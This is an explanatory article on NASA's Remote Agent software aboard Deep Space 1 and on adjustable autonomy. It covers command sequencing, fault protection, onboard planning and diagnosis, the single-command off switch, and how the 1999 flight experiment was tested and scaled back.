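# NASA's Remote Agent and adjustable autonomy in spacecraft and life-support control

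## Commanding a spacecraft from Earth, and what adjustable autonomy means

A system has adjustable autonomy if its level of autonomy can change while it operates. A person, another system, or the system itself may raise or lower the level. In the 1990s NASA engineers built two well-known control programs around this idea. Ames Research Center in California and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) produced Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence program that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during two runs in May 1999. Johnson Space Center in Houston and its contractors produced 3T, a three-layered program that ran life-support equipment for crews in sealed test chambers. Both departed from the usual way of operating machines in space, in which people on the ground decide nearly everything in advance and the machine carries out their instructions at scheduled times.

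### Sequences, flight rules and telemetry

A spacecraft far from Earth normally works through a command sequence, a list of timed commands that a ground team writes, checks and transmits. According to *Chapter 15* of NASA's introductory guide to space flight, engineers responsible for the subsystems and scientists responsible for the instruments submit the commands they want, each with a time, and a sequence team merges them into one file that covers a week, a month or more. One load of commands may last for months during a quiet cruise between planets, while a much larger load may finish in hours near closest approach to a planet.

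Teams often run the sequence on a simulator before they send it. The simulator predicts how the craft will respond, and the team revises the sequence if it dislikes the prediction, according to *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, a 1998 paper by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues on how Remote Agent would fit into a working mission. Engineers later compare the prediction with what the craft did.

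The sequence must also obey the mission's flight rules, which say how the team must not operate the craft. Some rules cover faults that engineers found during development and never fully fixed, and others cover quirks of the design. A mission has hundreds or thousands of them, according to JPL's *FRESH*, the documentation for a present-day rule checker. A typical rule forbids command X in condition Y, or within so many seconds of command Z. A computer can easily find the commands, but the conditions are harder to check because they may depend on what has happened to the craft that day. The checker therefore clears the rules it can and often leaves 20 to 50 for people to settle. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) points out that flight rules can expose a bad sequence but cannot generate a good one. Someone still has to write the sequence, and this limit mattered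 to the designers of Remote Agent.

Controllers can also send commands for immediate execution. NASA considers this riskier than the ordinary process, which is safer largely because it is slower. A controller in a hurry may leave an error in a file, or a controller may pick the wrong file from several with similar names. Some projects forbid typing commands directly to the spacecraft because a single typo could endanger the mission.

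The spacecraft sends back telemetry, which consists of thousands of measurements of switch positions, voltages, temperatures and pressures. It arrives mostly during scheduled passes, when an antenna of the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of tracking stations, points at the craft. At least one person, a mission controller nicknamed the "Ace," is usually on duty during a pass. The Ace watches for readings outside their limits and follows a response plan that the project approved beforehand, which usually means contacting the relevant experts at any hour.

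### Signal delay

Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometers per second. At the start of May 1999, Deep Space 1 was about 103 million kilometers (64 million miles) away, and a signal took 11.5 minutes to go there and back, according to a mission log that SpaceDaily carried. By May 17, the day Remote Agent took control, the distance had grown to 120 million kilometers, according to Rayman (1999) in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. That works out to a signal time of 6 minutes 40 seconds each way.

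If a fault had occurred on the probe at noon that day, the first sign of it would have reached Earth at 12:06:40. A controller who replied instantly would have got a command to the probe at 12:13:20 and learned at 12:20 whether it worked. Real teams need time to read the data, argue about the cause and check the remedy, so their response would take far longer. With such a delay, an operator can stop an activity that lasts for hours, rewrite the next day's plan, or recover a craft that is holding still in a safe condition, but cannot steer. For Mars the round trip can take up to 40 minutes, so a driver on Earth could see each picture from a rover 20 minutes late and wait another 20 for the wheels to respond.

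Some faults can do serious damage before any sign of them reaches Earth. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, Morgan describes a valve that fails to close after letting high-pressure gas into a fuel tank. On Cassini, which orbited Saturn, the tank pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth, well over an hour later.

Waiting for a scheduled tracking pass can delay communication more than the signal's travel time does. Cassini's designers planned for eight hours of contact once a week outside busy periods. Between passes, a spacecraft may broadcast at a low rate, but there may be no one listening, and Pell and colleagues concluded that spacecraft could not generally summon prompt help. Deep Space 1 carried an experimental beacon to address this problem. It sent one of four tones, ranging from "all is normal" to "contact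 needed immediately," which a cheap antenna could receive during much of each day.

### Fault protection and safe mode

Because help from Earth may come late, part of the response is handled on board by fault protection, a set of routines that run alongside the sequence and react to failures. A monitor compares a measurement with a preset threshold. On some craft, it also counts consecutive readings past the threshold, so that a momentary glitch doesn't trigger a response. If the fault persists, the monitor triggers a preprogrammed response.

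The general-purpose response is safe mode. As Morgan describes it, the craft switches off all nonessential equipment, turns to an attitude that keeps its temperatures safe, sets up a radio link through a low-gain antenna, which doesn't need precise pointing, and ends the running sequence. It can then wait in this condition for days or weeks while people work out what went wrong.

According to Morgan, designers also hold that the craft should deal with a fault itself only where a response from the ground is impractical or would come too late. The ground team handles everything else, including all diagnosis and every return to normal operation. Critical events such as entering orbit are an exception. Stopping halfway could lose the mission, so designers rank finishing the event above the safety of the craft. Such fault tolerance requires expensive analysis, and Bernard and colleagues noted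 that missions traditionally provided it only for critical sequences.

Even a harmless entry into safe mode can delay work for days. On the evening of May 6, 1999, while controllers were sending the Remote Agent files to Deep Space 1, the probe's protective software detected a problem and put the spacecraft in standby. The team restored normal cruise by early the next afternoon. But the standby had deleted a software change that Remote Agent needed, and Rayman recorded that reinstalling it took until May 11.

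Fault protection also covers a loss of commands from Earth. A command-loss timer counts down from a preset value, such as a week, and restarts whenever a command arrives. If it reaches zero, the software treats the receiving equipment as failed and switches to backup hardware to try to restore contact. NASA's *Chapter 11*, on spacecraft systems, presents this as an ordinary example of fault protection. Conventional spacecraft have long been able to act on their own in some ways, mostly to protect themselves and signal that they need attention.

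### The definition and its four measures

In August 1998, Gregory Dorais, Peter Bonasso, David Kortenkamp, Barney Pell and Debra Schreckenghost, researchers from the Ames and Johnson groups, proposed a more flexible approach at a Mars Society conference. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* notes that designers typically fix a system's level of autonomy when they build it, and that many systems let the user choose only between automatic and manual. It defines adjustable autonomy as an autonomous system's ability to change its level of autonomy "to one of many levels while the system operates." The researchers listed four things that "level" can refer to and illustrated each with an uncrewed rover.

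| Measure | Rover at a lower level | Rover at a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the commands it executes | "Go straight 10 meters" | "Find evidence of stratification in a rock" |
| Number of subsystems it controls | Its motion or its science equipment | Both |
| Circumstances in which it overrides a person | No such safeguards | Blocks a command that would cause harm; recovers from a mechanical fault automatically |
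| Duration of autonomous operation | A day | A year |

A spacecraft can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. An ordinary deep-space probe may run for weeks without contact, which is a high level of autonomy by duration. Its fault protection can cancel a sequence that people wrote, so it also has some power to override them. But the commands it executes are mostly simple. Bernard and colleagues used a similar comparison to argue that Remote Agent did not differ in kind from conventional fault protection, since both act on the craft's current state and not on an operator's direct command. The largest change was in the complexity of the commands. Remote Agent accepted goal-based commands, in which operators say what to achieve and leave the detailed commands to the software. One such goal was to photograph certain asteroids over the next week and run the engine 90 percent of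 the time.

Measuring autonomy by the machine's ability to override people is awkward, because more autonomy for the machine then means less authority for the person at the controls. Dorais and colleagues wanted a rover to stop a crew member from accidentally overturning it or draining its batteries until it lost communication. They also wanted crews to be able to switch off autonomous control, partly or entirely, for maintenance and repair. A designer who accepts both demands has to decide beforehand which human commands the software may block.

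### Capable of intervention, seldom in need of it

The goal, according to the paper, is to "maximize the capability but minimize the necessity of human interaction" with the controlled system. A crew member should be able to take over only a rover's camera while the rover continues its mission, and to ignore the rover while it crosses long stretches of safe, uninteresting ground.

The argument for relying less on people was that crew time would be limited. A planning schedule for a 600-day stay on Mars allowed each person one hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. In a chamber test at Johnson Space Center, four crew members had each spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though engineers outside were available to help around the clock and the chamber held only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need.

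One reason not to aim for full autonomy was that the technology could not deliver it. The researchers could not foresee a rover in the near future that could follow an instruction to go out for ten days, find interesting images and soil samples, and return safely. Much of the development effort and computing power in a fully autonomous system also goes into situations it will probably never meet, and a rover might lack the electrical power to run the necessary computer. A system that can call on a human for help is simpler to design because the designers can leave the rare cases to the human. Even with a perfectly capable rover, people would sometimes want to drive it themselves.

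The argument is persuasive for a rover with a crew nearby, but only if the software can detect that it has reached its limits and someone can answer in time. Dorais and colleagues recognized the first condition at the lowest level of control, where they required each control routine to detect when conditions were outside the range it could handle and alert a supervisory program. Nobody can answer in time when a probe has to brake into orbit around Saturn, and Pell and colleagues accepted that autonomy was necessary in that case, whatever the cost or risk.

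The 1995 prototype of Remote Agent automated as much as possible. When its developers began writing flight code alongside ground operators, they learned that operators wanted to set the level of autonomy at any point in the mission. They added modes that ranged from traditional timed commands to high-level goals. Operators could then start with little autonomy and extend it as their confidence grew, or take back full control, for example to free a jammed solar panel.

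### Traded control

In traded control, a person and a machine hand a task, or parts of it, back and forth. Dorais and colleagues imagined a Mars base where crew members lift trays of ripe wheat onto a robotic carrier, which takes them to the harvesting area. The robot later brings trays of seedlings to the plant chamber, and the crew set them in place.

Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues identified the main problem with handing control back to a robot in a 1997 paper from Johnson, *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*. When the robot resumes work, it has no record of what the person changed or which steps the person finished. Ground controllers have the reverse problem with a probe that plans for itself. They know what a conventional probe should be doing at any moment because they wrote its sequence, but they cannot predict the exact state of a self-planning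 one, and a command from Earth may conflict with an activity already under way. Pell and colleagues considered forcing the craft into a known state before each command, which is predictable but may interrupt valuable work. They also considered sending information for the software to use when needed, which is less disruptive but gives operators less control.

A Mars base would benefit from a shared plan of activities and from sensors that track manual work. Dorais and colleagues described a crew member replacing a wick in a water-processing unit by hand. The control software keeps running during the job and raises an alert if the person forgets to turn the unit off first.

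### Who changes the level, who notices, and what happens if nobody does

The definition allows a person, another system or the system itself to change the level of autonomy, but a particular design may allow only some of them to do so. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) distinguishes "human-initiative" systems, in which only the operator switches levels, from "mixed-initiative" systems, in which the robot may also switch. A conventional spacecraft can enter safe mode by itself, but only people can return it to full operation.

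Supervisors who can change the level of autonomy also need to know when a change is due. Dorais and colleagues wanted to keep them informed without constant watching, using prominent alerts and quick access to the details behind them. In *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Schreckenghost listed why people had needed to step in manually during a chamber test at Johnson Space Center. The reasons included unavailable instruments, safety, novel operations and the fact that a user sometimes preferred different tactics. Alerts cannot cover all of these cases, because software may detect a missing instrument but cannot detect a preference that only the user knows about.

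If nobody steps in, the outcome depends on what the system does by default. According to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, JPL's press release for the start of the Deep Space 1 experiment, Remote Agent would stop and wait for help from Earth if a problem was too serious. That is a sound default for a probe cruising between planets, since waiting usually does little harm beyond the delay. A life-support system can't stop and wait in the same way, because the crew need breathable air continuously. Dorais and colleagues therefore required such a system to maintain at least minimal life support even while the crew had part of it switched off for maintenance.

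## Remote Agent: how the software planned, acted and diagnosed faults

Remote Agent ran on Deep Space 1's own computer as a layer above the flight software, the conventional program that operated the probe's devices. It sent commands to the flight software rather than operating the devices directly, and it received readings that a set of monitors had converted from raw measurements into categories such as high, low or nominal. Bernard and colleagues divide Remote Agent into four parts. The Mission Manager stored the long-term goals, and the Planner/Scheduler turned them into a plan. The Executive carried out the plan, while a program called Livingstone worked out the condition of the hardware and proposed repairs.

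### Models instead of written-out responses

Programmers of conventional flight software work out what the craft should do in a given situation and write down the steps. Remote Agent's programmers mostly wrote down facts about the craft, such as that the camera must not take pictures while the engine is thrusting. These facts made up the model, and general-purpose search programs looked for steps consistent with it. On its own, a flight rule only catches errors in a finished sequence of steps, but once it is in the model, every plan the search produces obeys it, provided the engineers stated it correctly.

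Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, rejected having engineers do this reasoning on the ground and load the answers in advance, because the possible combinations of failures grow exponentially with mission length. Conventional designers limit the number of combinations with simplifying assumptions, such as that only one fault occurs at a time. Muscettola and colleagues thought that these assumptions make software brittle or inefficient, and that this is one reason so many people have to stay involved in running a spacecraft.

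The Remote Agent team also disagreed with a common opinion in artificial intelligence that logical search is too slow for a system that has to react quickly. Many simple-looking deduction problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. The team expected the slow cases to be rare in practice if each search program had a narrow enough job. This approach worked well for diagnosis, but planning remained slow on the flight computer.

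The models left out most of the physics. Livingstone's model specified that a closed valve lets nothing through, but it had no equation for the flow through an open one, so it stayed the same if the hardware designers switched to a valve that produced more thrust. The models also covered only part of the probe, mainly the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control (which governs the craft's orientation) and some of the power switches. The flight software handled the rest.

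### From a daily goal to a camera command

For the 1999 experiment, the Mission Manager held only two goals: spend an hour a day on orbit determination (working out the probe's path), and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Deep Space 1 determined its orbit by photographing "beacon" asteroids, whose positions were already known.

The list of goals could in principle cover an entire mission, and controllers could edit it by command. The Mission Manager selected the goals for the next planning period, typically several days to two weeks in the general design, and reserved resources such as fuel for later periods. It passed the selected goals to the planner, along with the spacecraft state that the Executive predicted.

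The planner represented the future as a set of timelines, one for each aspect of the craft that could change, such as where it was pointing or what the camera was doing. A timeline has exactly one value at any moment. A stretch of time with a particular value is a token, for example "pointing at Earth from 9:00 to 11:00." In the model, each kind of token has conditions that other tokens in the plan must satisfy. An engine-thrusting token must come immediately between two engine-standby tokens and fall entirely within a period of steady pointing in the thrust direction. It also uses 2,416 watts.

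Earlier planning programs usually separated actions from states. Muscettola and colleagues dropped the distinction because it is hard to apply to a spacecraft. Turning looks like an action and steady pointing looks like a state, yet the thrusters may fire more often to hold the craft very steady than to turn it.

The planner started with an incomplete plan that contained the starting state and the goals. It looked for a flaw, such as a goal with no place on a timeline or a condition that nothing yet satisfied, and repaired it by adding a constraint. It repeated this until no flaws remained. The orbit-determination goal required pictures, so the planner got a list of asteroids from the navigation software and scheduled picture-taking tokens for them.

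These tokens had their own conditions. In the version that Muscettola and colleagues published, the camera had to be healthy, ready for use, and idle just before and after the picture. It drew 140 watts, and the craft had to point steadily at the target the whole time. If the craft was pointing at Earth, the planner added a turn toward the asteroid and got the turn's duration from the attitude-control software.

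Each addition to the plan could affect the timing of everything else in it. Suppose a 20-minute imaging session has to end by 14:00. It must start by 13:40, so the 30-minute turn toward the asteroid that precedes it must start by 13:10. The planner recalculated these ranges of possible times throughout the plan after every step. If the engine had to thrust in a fixed direction until 13:30, no start time would remain for the turn, so the planner would undo its most recent choice and try an alternative.

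This method, called chronological backtracking, is simple, but it can waste a lot of time when the choice that caused the trouble came much earlier. Programmers reduced the waste by assigning priorities to different kinds of flaw. Muscettola and colleagues reported that one plan, with 156 tokens and 186 timing constraints, took a search of 649 nodes, or intermediate plans. The search was about 64 percent efficient, where 100 percent would mean no backtracking.

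When the planner could find no legal position for a picture, it dropped that picture, as the engineers intended. In one of their test scenarios, the imaging periods had room for only some of the asteroids, so the planner had to reject the low-priority ones.

The finished plan also left many times open. It might give a range of start times for an activity, and the Executive would choose one during the flight, which narrowed the ranges for later activities. Muscettola and colleagues describe such a plan as an envelope of possible behaviors. The Executive needed time to recalculate the ranges, and it could not separate two events that were closer together than the time one recalculation took. The planner therefore finished by simplifying the network of constraints to minimize the Executive's calculations.

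### Carrying out the plan

The Executive broke each planned task into smaller steps until it reached individual commands, which it sent to the flight software one at a time. For the task "take navigation images," it commanded several snapshots and checked throughout that the camera was on.

The check follows from the Executive's definition of a goal as a state that must hold for a specified length of time. An ordinary command sequence can turn on a device at 10:00 and move on. The Executive instead placed a lock on the property "camera on" for as long as a task needed it. If the camera turned off, the Executive interrupted the tasks that depended on it and tried to turn it back on.

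The Executive's procedures contained alternatives for different circumstances. To start thrusting from standby, the Executive commanded the desired thrust level, waited for confirmation, and only then switched attitude control to the mode for flying under thrust. If the engine was already thrusting, the Executive only changed the thrust level.

This division of labor kept uncertain details out of the plan. Nobody could predict exactly how long the ion engine would take to start, so nobody could predict exactly how much thrust it would deliver in a given period. The planner could insert more thrusting periods than the craft might need, and the Executive would skip the rest once the engine had delivered enough thrust.

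The current plan included preparing the next one as an activity. The planner's model required fresh navigation results before planning began, so the current plan scheduled pictures and an orbit calculation first. The Executive then requested the new plan and kept running the old one until the new one was ready.

### Livingstone and the stuck camera switch

Livingstone's model described the hardware as connected components, including 12 power switches, 12 switch sensors and eight thruster valves. Each component had a set of modes. A switch's modes included on, off, stuck on and stuck off. Most components also had an "unknown" mode that was consistent with any behavior, so Livingstone could recognize unforeseen failures. A component could change modes in response to a command or, with a small probability, because of a failure.

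Livingstone tracked the Executive's commands and predicted the resulting sensor readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most probable combination of component modes that fitted both the commands and the readings. The search did not require a sensor on every part, which matters because sensors add weight and fail at least as often as the equipment they measure.

The engineers tested this process by supplying false readings that made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. In a six-day scenario designed for the flight, the plan called for turning off the camera after an imaging session, and the Executive sent the command. Livingstone's model predicted that the switch sensor would read "off" and that the current would fall, but the readings indicated that the switch was still on.

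A failed switch explains both readings. Two faulty sensors would also explain them, but that requires two separate failures. If each failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance, for example, the failed switch would be a thousand times more probable. Livingstone also shortened its search by recording conflicts. A switch that is off and a sensor that works cannot produce the reading "on," so the search could skip every combination that included both.

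Livingstone also used this model to plan repairs. The Executive specified the required state, and Livingstone searched for the least demanding way to reach it and returned the first command, which might be a simple retry or a device reset. Because a repair could disrupt other equipment, the Executive also listed conditions that the repair must not disturb. On Deep Space 1, for example, the mechanisms that swiveled the engine nozzle and the solar panels shared an electronics board, so resetting the board to fix the engine's mechanism meant temporarily losing control of the panels.

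The plan stayed in force during small repairs because its time allowances included some slack. In the camera scenario, every repair attempt failed. Livingstone then classified the switch as permanently stuck and returned no further recovery actions. The Executive ended the task as a failure and discarded the rest of the plan, because later activities might require the camera to be off. It put the craft in a standby state and requested a new plan starting from the current conditions. The planner produced one that left the camera on.

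The scenario then called for controllers to end the simulated fault and tell Livingstone that the switch worked again. A conventional spacecraft would usually have needed the ground team much earlier. The underlying flight software did not treat Remote Agent's standby state as a fault, and Remote Agent could leave that state without help from Earth.

Livingstone could sometimes choose a repair without identifying the exact fault. In another simulated fault, an error in the craft's orientation indicated that one of two thruster valves was stuck closed, but not which one. Switching to a different attitude-control mode would compensate in either case. The version that flew was still weak at handling ambiguous faults. After the flight, the developers wrote a version that tracked several likely explanations and reconsidered earlier explanations when new readings ruled them out.

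### An hour or more to make a plan

Deep Space 1 had a 20-megahertz processor and 128 megabytes of working memory, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. The project allotted Remote Agent 32 megabytes of the memory and up to 45 percent of the processor's time. The Executive and Livingstone together used about 20 percent of the processor's time, and the planner added about 25 percent when it ran.

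The experiment's plans were small by the standards of a computer on the ground. Bernard and colleagues report that each contained 15 to 25 activities for the Executive, 50 to 80 tokens and 90 to 134 constraints. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate using a quarter of the processor. Before the flight, Muscettola and colleagues expected that a plan for a full week might take up to eight hours.

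This was acceptable during a quiet cruise, when the planner could prepare the next plan while the current one ran. After a failure, however, the craft had to wait in standby for the new plan. Replanning on board took several times longer than a radio signal's 13-minute round trip, but it required neither an open radio link nor a ground team to diagnose the fault, write a new sequence and check it.

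During a close flyby, even a few minutes of planning would be too long. Muscettola and colleagues wrote that if a plan failed during a comet encounter, the comet would be out of sight before the planner finished a new one, and the mission would lose all the science from the encounter. Bernard and colleagues therefore judged the planner unsuitable where the craft had to respond within seconds or a few minutes. For critical phases, they recommended the Executive and Livingstone, which could react much faster, and suggested that engineers use the planner beforehand to help design the scripts.

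An earlier simulation showed how preparation could make up for slow planning. Dorais and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft whose main engine overheats when it has to brake into orbit around Saturn. The software shuts down the engine at once and turns to a backup it had prepared earlier. The planner updates the plan while the spacecraft cools. A backup gyroscope is also already warmed up when the one in use fails. A spacecraft with a slow planner can survive such emergencies, but only if the earlier plan included the right precautions and there is time to wait for the next plan.

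### Six ways to share control

Operators could hand over control to Remote Agent in stages. Bernard and colleagues list six arrangements, from sending single commands to setting goals. The right-hand column below shows the drawbacks of each arrangement for operators.

| What the ground team sends | What happens on board | What the operators give up |
|---|---|---|
| Single commands | The flight software executes them without Remote Agent | Nothing |
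| An ordinary command sequence | The Executive runs it | The chance to decide each step as it comes |
| A finished plan, as a script for the Executive | The Executive breaks tasks into commands and responds to faults | Knowledge of the exact commands and their timing |
| A finished plan, submitted as goals | The planner checks the plan and passes it to the Executive | The final check of the plan |
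| A plan with some goals left open | The planner completes it | The choice of activities for the open goals |
| Goals only | The planner makes the whole plan | The choice and order of activities, and a review before they begin |

The team originally intended to start the flight experiment cautiously, by sending the Executive a finished plan, and then move to full onboard planning. With a finished plan, the onboard planner played no part, and people could examine the plan beforehand. They knew the activities and the permitted time ranges, but could no longer predict which command the Executive would issue at a given second.

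When operators sent only goals, they might not see the plan until the spacecraft was about to carry it out, and the software decided which low-priority goals to drop. But the plan could start from the spacecraft's actual condition. Nayak and colleagues justified goal-based commanding by noting that operators do not know the exact conditions on a distant spacecraft.

Operators could also place a single activity on a timeline and leave the rest to the planner, which treated the activity as a goal, checked it against the model and added any supporting tasks it needed. They could also reserve time in a plan for a file of low-level commands. The planner had no model of the individual commands, so the people who wrote the file were responsible for what the commands did.

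Dorais and colleagues also list the possibility that the ground team sends commands while an onboard plan is running, and those commands may conflict with the plan. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues called the general approach "variable autonomy."

### How different was it from fault protection?

Bernard and colleagues argued that Remote Agent did not differ in kind from fault protection, and that engineers could likewise predict its behavior within certain bounds and gain confidence in it through testing. But in the same report, they admitted that no method existed for characterizing its expected behavior in novel situations, so the team found it difficult to specify the limits within which the software was guaranteed to act correctly.

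Remote Agent's small repairs, such as resetting a device when Livingstone proposed it, could look much like ordinary fault protection. But engineers write conventional fault responses in advance, so they can list and review them all before launch, even if they cannot foresee every situation that will trigger one. Remote Agent assembled its responses during the flight. Muscettola and colleagues designed it that way because nobody could write out a response to every combination of failures. Nayak and colleagues acknowledged that its ability to create new, untested sequences was a perceived risk.

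Conventional routines can also interact badly, and Bernard and colleagues point out that preventing this is a standard task for fault-protection engineers, with or without Remote Agent. Muscettola and colleagues also expected spacecraft engineers to be able to read the explicit models and check them against the mission's requirements without being experts in the search programs, a benefit that ordinary code lacks.

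Still, an engineer can check every fact in a model and fail to see what follows from all of them together. Bernard and colleagues sometimes ran into this problem when parts of a model rested on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down, and the parts interacted in unexpected ways. Their conclusion that confidence in complex behavior can grow out of confidence in each component's behavior is weakest in these cases. The claim that Remote Agent was no different in kind is therefore convincing for a retried switch command, but much less so for a new two-day plan that no person had seen.

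Testing could reduce the uncertainty, and the Deep Space 1 project also insisted on being able to turn Remote Agent off with a single command. More than two decades later, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that researchers had still not studied how people would operate missions with onboard planning and similar abilities in enough detail for designers to consider them in mission concepts.

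## How the Deep Space 1 team was persuaded to hand over control

Remote Agent's developers originally expected it to run Deep Space 1 for the entire mission. By the launch in October 1998, the project had reduced Remote Agent's role to an experiment of at most six days. The developers still had to convince the people responsible for the probe, which Garret (2012) valued at $150 million in *The Remote Agent Experiment*.

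Remote Agent's developers had no record of earlier flights. According to Freed, Bonasso and colleagues (2024), in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, a long history of use may be the best reason to trust complex software, and mission managers usually refuse to fly programs like Remote Agent because the programs' decisions are hard to inspect. The developers instead offered tests and reviews as evidence of how Remote Agent would behave, along with safeguards to limit the damage if it misbehaved.

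### From flight software to a six-day experiment

Spacecraft engineers at JPL and artificial intelligence researchers from JPL and Ames began a six-month project to build a prototype in May 1995. They tested it on a simulated arrival at Saturn in which a failure left no time for help from Earth, so the prototype did not need to let operators take part. After a successful demonstration that November, Deep Space 1 adopted Remote Agent as part of its flight software, and the developers joined the flight software team.

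A real mission would last two years or more, and the prototype would have made its operators go from managing details to delegating everything in a single step. The developers added the intermediate modes described earlier. They also let operators overrule Livingstone about the health of a device if its diagnosis was wrong or if they wanted to spare a part that was wearing out.

In March 1997 the project rebuilt this software on the flight software of Mars Pathfinder, a NASA Mars lander. Remote Agent became an experiment for the quiet cruise between encounters. Bernard and colleagues give the date of the change but not the reason. Erann Gat, who led work on the Executive and later changed his name to Ron Garret, attributed the change to delays. In an account quoted in lemonodor's *Lisp at JPL* (2002), he called the budget and schedule "impossibly tight" from the start. At a review attended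 by more than 100 people, the software integration engineer named Lisp, Remote Agent's main programming language, as the biggest cause of the delays, but Gat considered it a scapegoat.

Gat put more weight on management in a later podcast interview, CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*. Four teams from three institutions were building the system, and nobody was in charge of putting it together. One component, written in C, kept crashing and holding up the others. He admitted that his bluntness had also turned experienced spacecraft engineers against him. Because Gat advocated Lisp and was a party to the dispute, his defense of the language calls for some caution. In both accounts, though, the smaller role followed from delays.

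The smaller role made Remote Agent easier to accept, but it also separated the developers from the people they had to convince. The project told the developers to minimize contact with the flight team. Bernard and colleagues report that after delivering one interface program in December 1997, they had no significant contact with that team until February 1999, three months before the experiment. They learned some details of how the flight software worked only then, and they were still adjusting the Executive's models in April.

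The prototype had cost $500,000 and the work on the mission's flight software $4.5 million. The reduced experiment cost another $3 million.

### The manager program and the off command

The interface program, the Remote Agent Experiment (RAX) Manager, was part of the flight software on board at launch. Controllers later sent Remote Agent itself to the probe by radio. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software went through the manager, which responded to three control messages. "Start" unpacked Remote Agent and ran it, "stop" ended it cleanly, and "abort" killed it if the manager detected something abnormal.

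When Remote Agent had to stop, the manager first cut off its communication with the flight software and then shut it down. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily recover the spacecraft.

Either the ground team or the onboard fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. Fault protection could act without a signal from Earth, so the developers had to decide whether it or Remote Agent would respond first to a failure. They set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than fault protection's to give it a chance to fix the problem. If it took too long, fault protection would terminate it and handle the failure. Livingstone also monitored some power switches that Remote Agent did not control, so that it could request an end to the experiment if the power system entered a condition outside its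 models.

Because Remote Agent could be turned off by command, the developers thought it could endanger the probe only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending improper commands. They tested the first danger by having Remote Agent run a script that deliberately consumed those resources. This was useful because they did not need to know which bug might cause the overuse.

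Improper commands were harder to guard against, because a command can be valid in form but wrong for the situation. Engineers responsible for the probe's subsystems reviewed execution traces, which are records of what Remote Agent did during ground runs, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules. The engineers' review mattered because artificial intelligence researchers had written the models. The researchers had consulted the spacecraft's systems engineers, but Freed and colleagues report that the models needed many rounds of revision before they described the spacecraft correctly. The traces came from the scenarios the team expected to fly, so they were weak evidence about commands Remote Agent might issue after an unexpected failure.

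### The planned scenarios

The team planned to begin with a 12-hour run to build the project's confidence. People on the ground would make the plan, and the Executive and Livingstone would carry it out without the onboard planner or the ion engine. The run included photographing asteroids, responding to a simulated sensor failure and flipping a switch from a low-level script. If it succeeded, the six-day scenario would follow, with onboard planning, engine thrusting and the simulated camera fault described earlier.

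In March 1999 the project added two restrictions. Remote Agent was not allowed to turn off the camera, because of concerns about the effect on the camera's temperature, and it could run the engine for at most 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The six-day scenario called for about four days of thrusting and for turning the camera off three times. The developers replaced this scenario with a two-day one in which the simulated camera fault lasted the whole time, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

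According to Bernard and colleagues, the Deep Space 1 team was impressed by how quickly they produced the new scenario. The 12-hour limit also reduced how far a badly controlled engine could push the probe off course. But the shorter schedule left less spare time between activities, which made planning harder just as the Remote Agent team was trying to finish testing.

### Many cheap tests, few realistic ones

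In August 1997 the developers asked David Lehman, the Deep Space 1 project manager, what would persuade the manager of a future science mission to use Remote Agent. He replied with a list of questions. In one, he pointed out that flight software was already hard to test and that adding Remote Agent should make it harder. In their answer after the flight, the developers agreed that more possible combinations of conditions made correct behavior harder to guarantee. Their solution was to run most tests on cheap, fast simulations and save the realistic equipment for a few important cases.

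| Test platform | Equipment | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Ordinary computers, used to test the planner | 269, repeated for six software releases |
| Babybed | A faster processor than the probe's, with simulators written by the Remote Agent team | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | A flight processor running the real flight software, with the project's simulators | 10, run once |
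| Hotbench | A flight processor and spare flight hardware | 10, repeated for two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | A flight processor and spare flight hardware | 2, on the final release |

The cheaper simulators could run the six-day scenario in less than an hour by skipping idle periods. An automated tool ran tests overnight, so a full set took about a week, although people still had to analyze the results. The Hotbench ran in real time and other teams also needed it, so the developers ran only 10 tests on it in four weeks.

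They expected results from the cheap platforms to hold on the realistic ones because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every platform. This assumption is reasonable for decisions that follow from the models, such as which repair to try, but less reliable for errors that depend on the exact timing of events inside the computer. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* quotes a team member as saying they ran the program about 3,000 times before the flight and never saw the timing bug that later stalled it. Even if every run had reproduced flight conditions exactly, 3,000 runs without a failure would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in a thousand.

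The tests did find many other problems. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, including 233 for the planner, 100 for the Executive and 85 for Livingstone. Nayak and colleagues write that the team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. Neither paper explains the difference, but developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may account for much of it. Some of the 580 reports were also requests or reminders, so neither total is an exact count of defects.

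### Planner failures that the tests missed

In early 1999 the developers kept finding cases that the formal tests had missed, in which the planner worked correctly but could not finish a plan in the allotted time. These cases could easily arise after an unexpected event in flight, when the probe would be waiting for a new plan.

The team had designed those tests so that every pair of values for any two scenario parameters appeared in at least one test. If three parameters have ten values each, for example, there are 1,000 combinations, but 100 well-chosen tests can cover every pair. The method found many bugs in 1998, but it could not reliably find a failure that depended on three values at once. One such failure depended on the engine's start-up time, the time until the next period for photographing asteroids, and the duration of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid.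 The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

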